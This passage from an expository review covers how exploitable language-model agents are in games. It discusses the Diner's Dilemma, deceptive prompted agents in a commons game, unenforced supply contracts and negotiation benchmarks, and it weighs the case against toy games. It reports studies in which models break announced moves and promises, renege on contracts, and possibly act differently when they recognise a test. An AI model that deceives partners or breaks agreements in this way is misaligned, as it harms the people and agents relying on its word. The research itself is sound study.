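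Lekeas and Stamatopoulos traced the effect inside the models by measuring which move each layer favoured. In Llama-3-8B, the early layers favoured defection. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 near the end, before the last layer cut it to 0.39. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it ended at 0.82. The researchers could set the small model's probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 0.925 by fixing the strength of a single internal signal. They propose that the final probability predicts how models play when they reason step by step, but their own results contradict this, because the 70-billion-parameter model almost always defected in that condition.

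Instructions can produce cooperation as easily as labels can. In Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource and learned to keep their bids low, which benefited them all. The prompt had explained this benefit and told the agents to match low bids and punish exploitation. After a rival failed to cooperate, the weight the agents gave to others' payoffs fell to almost nothing. The model can therefore carry out a conditional strategy when told to, but the researchers didn't test it against an exploiter.

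### Frontier models around one table

Language models can lose a great deal even to opponents that weren't trained to exploit them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, the agents planned privately, announced a move to the others and then chose a move, which could differ from the announcement.

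The largest losses occurred in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split the bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each diner gets 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. Ordering the expensive meal always earns a diner more in that round than ordering the cheap one, and it guarantees at least 2 points, which is the security value.

| Group | Lone model's average | Average of the other four |
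|---|---|---|
| Five Llamas | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama with four GPTs | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama with four Claudes | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude with four GPTs | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When the other four order expensive meals, a diner who orders a cheap one loses 3.8 points and each of the others gains 1.2. The averages are therefore consistent with Llama choosing the cheap meal in about a third of rounds with GPT and half of rounds with Claude, while the others always chose the expensive one. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would, while GPT and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. Letting Llama speak last, after hearing everyone else, made its results worse.

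The agents saw every order and payoff and rated each other's trustworthiness after each round, yet the gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama had done very well when it played with copies of itself. GPT and Claude avoided exploitation when they played together, but each got 2 points instead of the 3 that full cooperation would have given.

GPT and Claude played the best move for a single round and did not search for Llama's weaknesses, so a dedicated exploiter might have taken even more. Exploitability also depends on the game. The gap between the lone model and the others was at most 0.45 in a public-goods game and small in the games that mainly required coordination.

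How exploitable an agent is depends heavily on whether it can retaliate against one particular player. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play for 30 rounds, with some instructed to be benevolent, some simply to maximise their payoff, and some to deceive others for their own benefit. In a four-player game, agents either picked apples or cleaned, which kept the apples growing for everyone. The table shows the results for one deceiver among three benevolent agents.

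| | Deceiver's average | Each benevolent agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 |

Messages nearly doubled the deceiver's payoff, because the others went on cleaning while it promised to do its share. The others could not withhold apples from the deceiver without also harming one another. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where the partner could defect in return, a deceiver averaged 1.69 against an agent that maximised its own payoff, whereas two payoff-maximising agents averaged 2.33 together. The deceivers broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, which gave their partners plenty of evidence of deception. But the deceivers were following a prompt, and had not learned from their instructions or training which promises would work best on these victims.

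### Contracts and concessions

Longer business dealings give an exploiter more chances and a victim more time to react. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had models agree on a supply contract and then carry it out over several weeks. Prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing, and nobody enforced the contract. The researchers also computed three reference players:

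- The complier earns as much as it can while keeping to the contract.
- The exploiter plays the best response to the complier, without regard for the contract.
- The conditional complier keeps to the contract until it sees a violation, and then plays the best response to the exploiter.

The researchers use the exploiter to test how well an agent withstands adversarial play. The exploiter is a stronger opponent than a script that always defects, but they computed its moves against the ideal complier rather than against each language model. An exploiter fitted to a particular model could, for instance, learn how large a violation that model overlooks.

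The language models themselves exploited cooperative partners, breaking agreements with them in 16 to 90% of games, often when the contract was easy to fulfil. Telling the models not to do this, or adding institutional incentives, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1% but considerably reduced profit.

In negotiations, a model can concede too much before any contract exists. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) finds that a small model often gave up too much when the other side resisted. Training it to imitate examples raised the rate of excessive concessions to 29.4%, while reinforcement learning made its concessions more selective. Arumugam and colleagues saw the same effect of imitation in a bargaining game over three kinds of items, where opponents' advantage over Gemma rose from 0.06 to 6.03 after imitation and fell back to 0.14 after SEPO. Imitation raised exploitability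 in all four of their negotiation tests but in only one of the other six, so their figures don't support their broader conclusion that it weakens resistance in all their games.

A model can also have a low exploitability score in bargaining and still do badly. If it refuses every deal with an opponent that insists on 7 or 8 of the 10 units, the opponent gains no advantage over it, but the model gets nothing either.

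Language models may also be too weak as opponents to show how much a negotiator could lose. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reports that current models often fail to exploit knowledge of the other side's reservation value, the worst terms it would accept. The benchmark therefore uses a scripted rational adversary that exploits this information. The script makes the same concessions whatever model it faces, so it shows how much a negotiator can lose when its reservation value leaks, but it doesn't learn how to extract that value.

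### The case against toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* objects that experiments like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma say little about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It gives four reasons:

1. The games are too simple for their results to carry over to complex situations, while in complex games it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
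2. Language models react strongly to framing, and have probably met the classic games in their training data.
3. Current models are not very strategic, so what looks like cooperation may be incompetence.
4. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments strongly support the second reason, since changing two labels removed the behaviour being studied. The third reason has become weaker. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, GPT and Claude consistently chose the move that earned most in a round. In the settings where models broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the deviation in over 90% of cases. An agent that yields because it cannot work out its own interests may also stop yielding as its abilities improve, so its present exploitability is a poor guide to how exploitable its successors will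 be.

These objections weaken the evidence that models are safe more than the evidence that they are exploitable. If a trained exploiter persuades GPT-OSS-120B to give up its coins, the model has a real weakness, even if the game is artificial. But a model that resists two scripts in a familiar game may have learned nothing that applies elsewhere.

The foundation proposes to study properties of agents separately. Some research would establish how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and other research would measure how strongly a given agent has it. The foundation's list includes exploitability, which it defines by how easily others can exploit an agent and whether the agent protects itself or penalizes them. The list also includes related abilities, such as judging whom to trust, and the assumptions an agent makes about strangers. Researchers can test one property in many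 different tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the effects of wording, and some tasks need not look like tests.

Exploitability is harder to isolate than most of these properties because it depends on the opponent. Llama 4 Maverick earned 2.99 with copies of itself and 0.02 with Claude in the same game. To measure exploitability across many tasks, researchers would still need an exploiter that adapts to the agent in each task, and they would have to specify whether they are counting the exploiter's gain or the agent's loss. The foundation also still sees a use for simulated dilemmas, to check whether agents with known properties interact as predicted.
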